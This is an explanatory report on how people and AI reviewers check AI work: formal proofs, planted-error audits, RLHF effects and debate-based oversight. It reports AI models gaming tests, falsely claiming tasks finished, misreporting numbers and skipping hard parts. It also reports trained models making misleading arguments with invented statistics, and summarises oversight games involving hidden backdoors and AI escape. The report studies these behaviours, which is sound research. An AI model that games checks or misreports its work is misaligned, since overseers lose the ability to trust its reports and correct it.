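Formal proof also makes length much less of a problem for the reviewer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that an AI had written in 11 days. Nobody could read all of that, but a computer could check it. The Xena post describes an attempt to check the proof that ran out of memory and another that succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

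People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. Xena gives a short piece of Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is at least 3. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. No proof of it would pass, so someone trying to prove it would eventually discover the mistake. An error that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because a proof can pass without establishing the intended result.

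Sometimes the Lean code covers only part of a paper. Xena estimates that of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that the code did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might think a computer had checked the whole result.

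Even reading a theorem's statement can be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. The definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition could easily have made it false.

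Checkability within mathematics has also changed quickly. Hales reports that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor. In 2026 AI began to formalize major theorems in days or weeks. Proofs became much easier to check, even though reviewers had not become better mathematicians. Lean still cannot show whether a conjecture was worth proving or a new definition will be useful, so those judgments are about as hard to check as before.

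### Passing the check without doing the job

A software test, like a formal statement, is a substitute for what the user wants. Code can pass a project's tests and still be unfit to merge, as holistic scoring showed. An AI system can also cheat (reward hacking), for example by writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer.

AI companies measure this with impossible coding problems, whose tests no honest solution can pass. Any solution that passes must be a cheat, so the experimenters do not have to judge the quality of the code. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for that model and Claude Opus 4.6. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures for Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The figures for the two newest models are from peralice, based on a benchmark still in development whose tasks offer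 opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Date | What it did | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Cheated on impossible coding problems | 45% (37.5% when told not to) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Cheated on impossible coding problems | 37.5% (20% when told not to) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task | 29% |
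| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Cheated when given the opportunity | About 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Cheated when given the opportunity | About 10% |

The tests differ, so the rates are not all comparable. Telling a model not to cheat helped, but Mythos Preview still cheated on a fifth of the impossible problems.

Cheating makes an automatic check less trustworthy as tasks get harder. Suppose that an AI cheats on 45% of the tasks it cannot do honestly and that every cheat passes. The tests then act like a reviewer with a false acceptance rate of 45%. If the AI can do 90% of the tasks honestly, about 5% of the work that passes is fake. With the same tests, that share rises to 31% if the AI can do half of the tasks honestly and 80% if it can do only a tenth. These figures may be too high, since some attempts to cheat fail and a model may cheat less on problems that are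 hard but possible. Still, Redwood Research also found cheating quite common when running agents on very difficult tasks.

A low cheating rate can also be misleading. When peralice first tested Fable 5.2, the model appeared not to cheat at all in most of the environments. An automatic grader had flagged some runs, but the model's account of its work was so convincing that peralice suspected the grader was wrong. The code showed that the grader was right, because Fable 5.2 had misreported some of the numbers in its solutions, and the differences changed what the solutions did. Comparing a report with the code is easy, but the reviewer has to think of doing it.

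Relying on real-world use to expose cheating works for a shopping website, where failures appear quickly and do little harm. Code that only satisfies its tests will break when customers use it, and somebody will complain. This approach works badly for a bridge, or for research that is supposed to show that an AI is safe. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake.

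### Does skill carry over to work that is hard to check?

If training works best where feedback is reliable, AI should excel first at the kinds of work that people can check best, which would help oversight. For example, AI can now write formal proofs that no mathematician could read in full but that mathematicians can still check.

The danger is that people will also use AI for work they cannot check, and trust it because it does so well on work they can check. If its skill does not carry over, the results will be poor and reviewers may not notice. Even if it does, people will not be able to confirm that the results are good.

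Redwood Research suspects that learning to look good generalizes more easily than learning to do good work. It found that Anthropic's models were improving faster at making their output seem useful than at making it useful, especially on work that was hard to check. On large, loosely specified tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would skip the difficult parts and then report that it had finished. When asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it would usually say that it had not. Redwood Research blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. It guesses that they have rewarded models for leaving out parts where a failure would be obvious and not mentioning the omission.

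In April 2026 Redwood Research estimated about a 70% chance that this behavior would be greatly reduced within a year on the kind of work it was then giving to AI. It thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and programs cannot check the result. Fable 5.2's lower cheating rate fits the optimistic part of that forecast, but its false reports show that the problem remained even on checkable code.

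Training on a checkable substitute might help. For example, to teach a model to design experiments that reveal whether an AI is honest, developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with this. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, a model could predict them perfectly without learning much about honesty. And somebody would still have to judge the model's new experiments to find out whether the skill had carried over, which people could not do reliably.

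Leike is more optimistic. He suggests that researchers could write a detailed scoring guide and revise it whenever a model finds a way to exploit it. They could also let models try many ideas, keep the promising results and ask for several replications. Leike says that decisions requiring research taste take up very little of the time spent on alignment research. Their share of the time may understate their importance, since one bad choice of direction can waste months of well-checked work. Leike also says that researchers will be able to understand the work of an AI about as capable as they are, but he considers aligning much more capable systems an unsolved problem.

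Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on research questions that scientists settled after a model's training data ends. Answers to these questions were once hard to judge but can now be checked, so the experiments could show whether a model trained on checkable tasks has also learned to handle fuzzier ones. But questions that scientists have settled are probably easier to judge than open ones, so a model could do well on them and still fail on the work that reviewers are least able to check.

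## Why do knowledgeable reviewers miss subtle errors?

An error can be hard to notice even in short work that is easy to check. Suppose a ten-line proof divides both sides of an equation by *a* − *b*, a few lines after assuming that *a* equals *b*. This is division by zero, and anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm it in seconds once somebody points to the line. A reader knows to look for a mistake if the proof ends with 2 = 1, but if the conclusion is believable, the reader may see ten ordinary steps and approve it.

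How subtle an error is depends on the reviewer and the time available as well as on the error itself. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula for this from the mathematics of searching for hidden objects. The chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is

$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where κ is the average time this reviewer needs to find it. If κ is five minutes, a ten-minute review catches the error 86% of the time. If κ is 30 minutes, the same review catches it 28% of the time, and reaching 86% takes an hour.

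The formula assumes that the reviewer would eventually find the error, which is not always true. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate educational videos, one of which put DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and watching the video again would not have helped them find the error. One admitted to not knowing enough to judge it.

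### Errors that survive training on approval

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain obvious errors and 100 contain subtle ones. Reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, and wrongly reject 10% of sound work. Developers then train the AI on the reviewers' approval, and this training removes all the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones.

| | Before training | After training |
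|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 200 | 100 |
| Flawed outputs that reviewers accept | 75 | 70 |
| Sound outputs that reviewers accept | 720 | 810 |
| Detection rate | 62.5% | 30% |
| Flawed share of accepted work | 9.4% | 8.0% |

The AI now makes half as many errors, but its users are barely better off, because reviewers were already catching nearly all the errors that training removed. Review used to cut the flawed share of the work by more than half, from 20% to 9.4%, but now cuts it by only a fifth, from 10% to 8.0%. The reviewers' detection rate has fallen even though they are as skilled as before.

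This example assumes that training never makes an error harder to see, but rewarding approval also rewards hiding errors. Correcting an obvious error raises the output's chance of approval from 5% to 90%. Making the error subtle raises it to 70%, about three-quarters of the same gain. If training corrected 80 of the 100 obvious errors and disguised the other 20, 88% of outputs would be sound, up from 80%. But 9.6% of accepted work would be flawed, slightly more than before training.

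### A disputed demonstration

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training on approval can disguise errors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, though an automatic stand-in for human raters usually supplies the reward. Wen and colleagues trained small models, since long superseded, to answer questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and to solve programming problems, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. The 35 reviewers of the answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who reviewed programs had ten minutes and could run tests.

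Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the models became hardly any more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 65% with one kind of reward and from 47% to 70% with another. In programming, it rose from 30% to 48%. Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work, using the full three minutes on answers in both cases and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

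The errors changed after training. Before, a wrong answer often came with an argument that contradicted itself. Afterward, the arguments were consistent, and invented statistics made some of them look authoritative. Wrong programs became harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, whereas earlier ones typically failed the first. In programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests, to imitate how the students checked programs.

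Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup produced much of this effect. The code cut the stories so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When the researchers gave both models the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

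They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so the original finding that reviewers accepted more of the wrong outputs, with no less effort, still stands. But the original study is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. A model that can get the answer right has more to gain from doing so than from disguising a mistake, as in the example above. The danger is greatest where neither the model nor whoever rewards it can tell what is right, which roughly describes fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

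*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different test. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, but all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured became more common, including empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements). This shows that approval and misleading language rose together, but not how often a careful reviewer would notice the misleading language.

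### Noticing a flaw and naming it

A reviewer can reject flawed work for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) introduces five datasets for testing whether reviewers can identify an error, separately from whether they can detect that one exists. Each contains worked solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. A reviewer first decides whether a solution is flawed and then says what the flaw is, and an AI judge compares that description with the experts'.

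The table gives the share of flaws that reviewers named correctly, for the datasets with human results. Yes-or-no scores are harder to compare because Recchia and colleagues report them as F1, which depends on how much of the material is flawed. For example, someone who accepted everything would score 0.44 on the medical exam questions and 0.87 on surgery.

| Material | Flaws named by people | Flaws named by the best AI model |
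|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions selected to be hard for AI | 34% | 80% |
| Surgery, judged sentence by sentence | 85% | 82% |
| Contract and evidence law, judged sentence by sentence | 59% | 82% |
| Lojban (an invented language), judged sentence by sentence | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons | 26% | 40% |

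People named between 26% and 87% of the flaws, depending on the dataset. Within medicine alone, clinicians named 34% of flaws in one dataset and 85% in the other. A single clinician reviewed the exam questions, while the surgery figure comes from a majority vote of three. A flaw in one sentence is also easier to pin down than a flaw in a whole solution. The law figures are less certain because that dataset has only 40 solutions.

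The last row comes closest to testing subtlety alone. Both people and AI models often missed errors in arguments that reached the right verdict. Reviewers can infer from a wrong verdict that some earlier step must be wrong, but they had no such clue here. Some of the low scores may be due to ambiguity, though, because the experts often disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments.

AI judges that are equally good at noticing flawed work can differ in how often they identify the flaw. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but it identified the flaw less often. That may not matter if the judge only has to accept or reject the work, but it matters if someone has to correct it. A judge that rejects flawed work because of a superficial cue may also stop rejecting it when training removes the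 cue.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Giving reviewers more time should help with errors they would eventually find. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes per question to research online without generative AI. The 48 questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, and each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which the researchers described as usually but not always correct, and gave new estimates before and after their research. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

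GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants got 74% right without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. On the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants' average confidence in its answer increased after the research. One participant concluded that the answer had to be right because nothing they found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

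That reasoning is partly sound. Suppose a reviewer is 75% confident in an answer, and research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If the research turns up nothing, the reviewer's confidence should rise to 81%. A reviewer who thinks the research would expose 90% of wrong answers will go up to 97%. But a well-calibrated reviewer's average confidence in wrong answers should fall, to 57% if the research exposes 30% of them. The participants' average rose instead, which suggests that they overestimated how much their research would reveal or counted irrelevant facts in the answer's favor.

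GPT-4 gave wrong answers to only 12 of the questions, and most participants were not specialists in these subjects. Specialists might search better, but they will be in a similar position once AI work goes beyond what they know.

The same paper offers a less encouraging explanation of the 2022 sandwiching result on MMLU, in which people using an AI model scored higher than either the people or the model alone. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. They did best when they did not converse with the model, and conversations that ended in a wrong answer were longer on average. A rough calculation also supports this explanation. People who score 57% on four-option questions know about 43% of the answers if they guess the rest. If they relied on a 66% accurate model instead of guessing, they would score about 80%. Participants could therefore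 have reached their actual score of 75% without noticing any of the model's mistakes.

Reviewers who are able to catch an error can also miss it because they trust the drafter and check less. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs drafted by another AI, each with nine figures. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment tested a single AI model with explicit penalties for checking and for missed errors, so people may behave differently.

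### Are AI errors harder to spot than human ones?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to spot than those in human research. The best supported is optimization pressure, the selection effect described above. AI training selects for human approval more directly than a scientist's career does. Wen and colleagues showed that reviewers can get worse at catching errors as a result, though their setup encouraged this effect.

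There is also some evidence that reviewers miss errors because they share the author's weaknesses. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they may make the same mistakes and overlook the same ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran AI models three times each on papers with planted errors and found that combining different models caught additional errors but rerunning the same model did not. The study tested AI reviewers, so it is only an inference that errors in AI-written work are correlated in the same way.

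The third reason is that AI can produce far more research than people can, which puts reviewers under pressure to work faster. If Lijo's formula is right, rushing reduces detection proportionally more for subtle errors. Cutting a review from ten minutes to five lowers the detection rate by about a quarter, from 86% to 63%, for an error with a κ of five minutes, and by nearly half, from 28% to 15%, for one with a κ of 30 minutes.

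The other two reasons are mostly conjecture. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make mistakes unlike those people make, which reviewers will not think to look for. In their example, an AI agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. But a strange mistake can also stand out, as when an agent keeps repeating an action that does not work. Their last reason is that research on aligning superintelligent AI may depend on arguments that no human can follow. The nearest current case is a formal proof that is too long for a person to read but that a computer can check.

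None of these experiments had reviewers look for both AI errors and human errors in otherwise similar work, so the claim that AI errors are harder to spot is based on plausible mechanisms rather than a direct comparison.

### AI critics

One response is to have AI look for the errors that people miss. The AI judge in EduPanel flagged the misplaced DNA replication that 12 people had accepted. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on published AI papers, most of them presumably peer-reviewed. The checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 of the papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%) and considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, an average of more than one per paper.

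Scientists who judged AI and human reviews for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) said an AI reviewer had raised a major issue that no human reviewer mentioned. One scientist found the AI reviews very good on technical matters but thought the human reviews made points that come only from years of experience.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured the detection rates of 12 AI reviewers by planting 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a changed sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The best caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on the original papers. Nearly all caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones.

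The subject mattered most for misquoted sources. In astrophysics, a system that always retrieved and read the cited papers caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning, three systems that weren't required to read the cited papers caught 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had already learned more of the machine learning literature. If so, how hard an error is for an AI reviewer to spot depends partly on the reviewer's training data, just as teachers who didn't know the biology couldn't spot the biology error.

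In Litvak's experiment, the best of several AI systems caught 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. An omission leaves no suspicious sentence for a reader to notice. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the best system made 512 comments on ten papers, and someone would have to go through them to find the 71 planted errors it caught.

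Critics can also help people who still make the final decision. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court filings against people in debt met legal requirements. With an AI assistant that cited passages from the filings, they worked faster and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, to about 94%. On three of the requirements, they made 47% to 62% fewer errors.

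An AI assistant's design matters when the assistant is wrong. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested how well people identified which legal provision applied to illegal online content. When the AI made an error, people using "evaluative AI" were 28 percentage points more accurate than those using a conventional assistant that explained its answers. Evaluative AI generally presents evidence for and against the options and leaves the choice to the person. This approach may also limit the confirmation bias that comes from seeing the AI's answer first.

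### Training and testing reviewers

Warning reviewers that an AI can be wrong does not seem to be enough to make them catch its errors. Dong and colleagues told their 12 raters that the AI judge could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, and secretly replaced some of those scores with wrong ones. The raters caught 44% of the planted scores and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ones. On a five-point scale, they caught 29% of scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four, the largest error the scale allows. Raters who did notice a problem rarely changed their own scores.

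Practice with feedback might work better, but the evidence comes from AI reviewers. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labeled mistakes, was more accurate than much larger models at locating the first mistake. OpenReviewer-8B, another small model, learned from about 79,000 reviews of machine-learning papers but caught less than 3% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, even in its own subject. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a reviewer learns more from seeing known errors than from imitating other reviewers, who may have missed errors themselves.

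Detailed instructions can also help AI reviewers. Replacing a one-sentence request with a long set of instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate in astrophysics from 37% to 53%, but left GPT-5.5's almost unchanged at about 61%. Bowkis and colleagues think that selecting and training human judges will probably not be enough for the hardest research, because human judgement has limits that training cannot remove. Their argument is about future work, and none of these experiments tests it.

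Planted errors can give reviewers practice, test them continually, and provide a rough estimate of how many errors remain. In *To Err Is Human*, the AI checker caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. It also found 263 confirmed real mistakes in 60 papers. If it caught the same share of real mistakes as planted ones, those papers contained about 438, and it missed about 175. If the real mistakes were harder to see than the planted ones, it missed more.

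How subtle the planted errors are depends on who writes them. AI systems caught Litvak's first set so easily that it was useless for comparing the systems, and it took several attempts to make the errors hard enough. Dong and colleagues left out errors that raters could not have verified from the video, a rule that would have excluded an error like the DNA mistake.

A fixed set of planted errors also goes out of date as the AI improves. Suppose a company tests its reviewers with equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, like those in the earlier example. The reviewers will catch 62.5% of the planted errors both before and after the AI is trained on approval, but after training they will catch only 30% of the errors the AI actually makes. To notice the drop, the company would have to keep replacing its planted errors with ones that resemble the AI's latest undetected mistakes. It can find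 those mistakes only by paying for a much slower and more thorough review of a sample of accepted work.

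## Do reviewers' results follow the subject or the kind of task?

An AI critic that catches errors in psychology papers may be no help with contracts. To learn what its success depends on, researchers have to try one review method on several tasks and compare the results. Most experiments that do this test debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, a person or another model, decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, including ones the judge would not have found alone.

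The usual comparison is with consultancy, in which a model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The experimenters assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge is like a reviewer whose only help comes from whoever produced the work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

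### When the judge cannot see the evidence

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran both methods on nine sets of two-option questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models judged, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. All are now long superseded. In three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that contained the answer, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Five sets had no article and covered college exams, school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The last set combined text with images.

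Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is harder to beat. On tasks with a hidden article, debate made every judge except Gemma 7B more accurate than it was alone. On tasks with no hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, while the weakest and strongest judges did worse with debate than alone.

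Debate had an advantage here when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. That can happen in any subject: an auditor may not have the receipts, and a doctor may not have the patient's earlier scans. Kenton and colleagues used one collection of graduate-level science questions both with and without a hidden article, which is a good way to change the task while keeping the subject the same. But their main analysis averages the sets within each type, so it cannot show how much the subject mattered.

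Of the three features, hidden evidence is closest to checkability, because a judge cannot compare a claim with an article they have not seen. But the remedy is simpler than for most work that is hard to check, since someone can show the judge the article. Every judge did better with the article than with debate. Some of debate's benefit therefore came from finding the right passage, so the result is weak evidence about cases where reviewers can see everything but cannot follow it.

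### Four games of oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared methods of oversight by turning them into games. A usually weaker model, the Guard, tries to stop a stronger one from getting away with something. Engels and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for its skill in each role. The Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

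where *E<sub>G</sub>* is the Guard's rating in that game and *E<sub>H</sub>* is its opponent's. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability. These estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

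| Game | The Guard's job | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Which side gains more from greater ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Guard |
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly killing the others | 13.5% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Find a malfunction that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% | Guard |

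Most of the fivefold range comes from the games' rules, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that oversight depends on the kind of task. A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas random players almost never win the other games. Compared with guessing, the 51.7% in debate may be the worst result of the four.

The 10% for Backdoor Code is extrapolated from fitted lines. In the games that Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest models did not win much more than half the time against the weakest Guards. Stronger models won more often, but only because they were better at writing backdoors that worked. Once a backdoor worked, a stronger model was no more likely to get it past the Guard. The fitted trend therefore reflects the attacking models' programming skill more than any growing difficulty of review.

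One comparison within Debate avoids the problem of different rules. Judges with greater general ability did better on questions about misconceptions, stories and logic, but hardly better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with short articles. This difference does not support the subject-by-subject view, because BoolQ is not a subject in the sense that medicine is. The comparison also does not show which feature of the questions caused the difference.

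### Similar tasks, different judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to changing only the subject. It used programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule and fills in a grid. Both kinds of task are short, and a program can score the answers. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a copy of that model acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Neither debater had to defend an answer it considered wrong. The last column shows how much the judge's macro-F1 score improved over hearing only from the proposer. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

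| Subject | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
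| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate worked in both subjects, but in programming it worked for only one of the three pairs of models. Results in programming varied by about 14 points between pairs, but the best was within two points of both puzzle results. Neither the subject nor the kind of task can explain the variation among the programming pairs, because all three worked on the same problems.

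According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing, the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken and summarized the objection as if it were testimony. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected hardly any more of the right solutions. Being better at solving the problems was not enough, since the only one of the three programming pairs to benefit had the smallest gap in solving ability.

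Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The puzzle tests also used different models from the programming tests and were much harder for the judges, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of subject. It does show that a reviewer's own ability and habits can determine whether a method works at all. The earlier formula for a reviewer's accuracy has terms for subject and kind of task but leaves these out.

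Another experiment, which gave people and AI judges the same questions, supports this. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterward.

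People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate but did not improve with a consultant. The starting figure is below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. Even 58% is not far above the 50% people could have scored by guessing. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant.

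Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one question improved people's answers to a different question on the same topic. An improvement would suggest that reviewers' success depends partly on the subject, since learning about a topic would help with all the work in it. Accuracy on the other question rose from 51% to 58%. The researchers describe this as transfer, but the change was far from statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

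The judge's ability can also affect how much extra debate helps. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train models, and weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning step by step and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Extra rounds helped this judge more than the normal one. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, which involved no training, a single critique provided almost all the benefit. The training study also describes a critic that ignored the mathematics, routinely invented quotations and easily swayed the judge, so even one of the most checkable subjects offers little protection when the judge can't check the work.

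### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate also has a weakness that these experiments were probably too small to reveal. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the method, described it in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Years earlier at OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the context. Barnes found several ways for the dishonest debater to win and fixed all but one. In that one, the dishonest debater presented a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, although neither debater knew where. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake, and the other would ask why nobody could point to it.

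This is known as the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. If the honest debater has to name the false step, they can only guess, with a one in a hundred chance of being right. The error is then too subtle for both the reviewer and the AI helping them. Irving expects the problem to affect any form of scalable oversight that relies on models to explain their work, because even a superintelligent model may be better at finding evidence for a false claim than at finding the evidence against it.

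Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the need to find the false step. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true, and the prover can challenge those estimates. In a comment on the protocol, Irving says the argument must be stable and compact, and the prover must know how to answer the claims correctly.

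An argument is stable if small errors in the estimates make little difference to the conclusion. A chain of 100 independent steps is not stable, because every step has to hold:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

Raising the estimate for each step from 99% to 99.9% changes the conclusion from probably false to probably true, and few estimators could tell 99% from 99.9%. The effect is much smaller when a conclusion depends on the majority of nine independent pieces of evidence, each 70% reliable like the nine reviewers in the earlier example. Adding the same 0.9 percentage points to each piece raises the majority's chance of being right only from 90% to 91%.

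These requirements concern how an argument fits together, and a task's subject would not predict whether it meets them. By this reasoning, a long informal proof is a poor candidate for the protocol, even though mathematics is a very checkable subject. A historical claim with many independent sources is a better one, but the sources do have to be independent. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, argue that debate and similar methods may fail on safety research because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Irving also requires that the prover know the answers. Without this requirement, he says, mathematical tricks can always make a problem appear to have plenty of independent evidence.

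Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody has a good solution to obfuscated arguments. He has also written that experiments since the original work have been too underpowered to detect the problem. One reason may be that the debates are short. People can debate for hours, but Irving says AI debaters can't sustain a debate beyond a few exchanges. Carro and colleagues' debates had three turns of 100 words, which leaves little room for an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw.

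People disagree strongly about how far research of this kind can go. In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, at a conference on alignment. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligent AI to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signaled that he strongly disagreed. However, Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies' current mixture of scalable oversight, character training and monitoring could work but seemed "very dicey". His new organization, Resolution, is looking for theoretical obstacles and for small experiments that would expose them before AI becomes superhuman.

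### The case for subject area

So far the experiments have found little sign that the subject itself matters. But they mostly tested judges' accuracy on one question at a time. Outside an experiment, the subject also determines how many qualified reviewers there are, which tools they have, how soon mistakes show up and how much harm they do.

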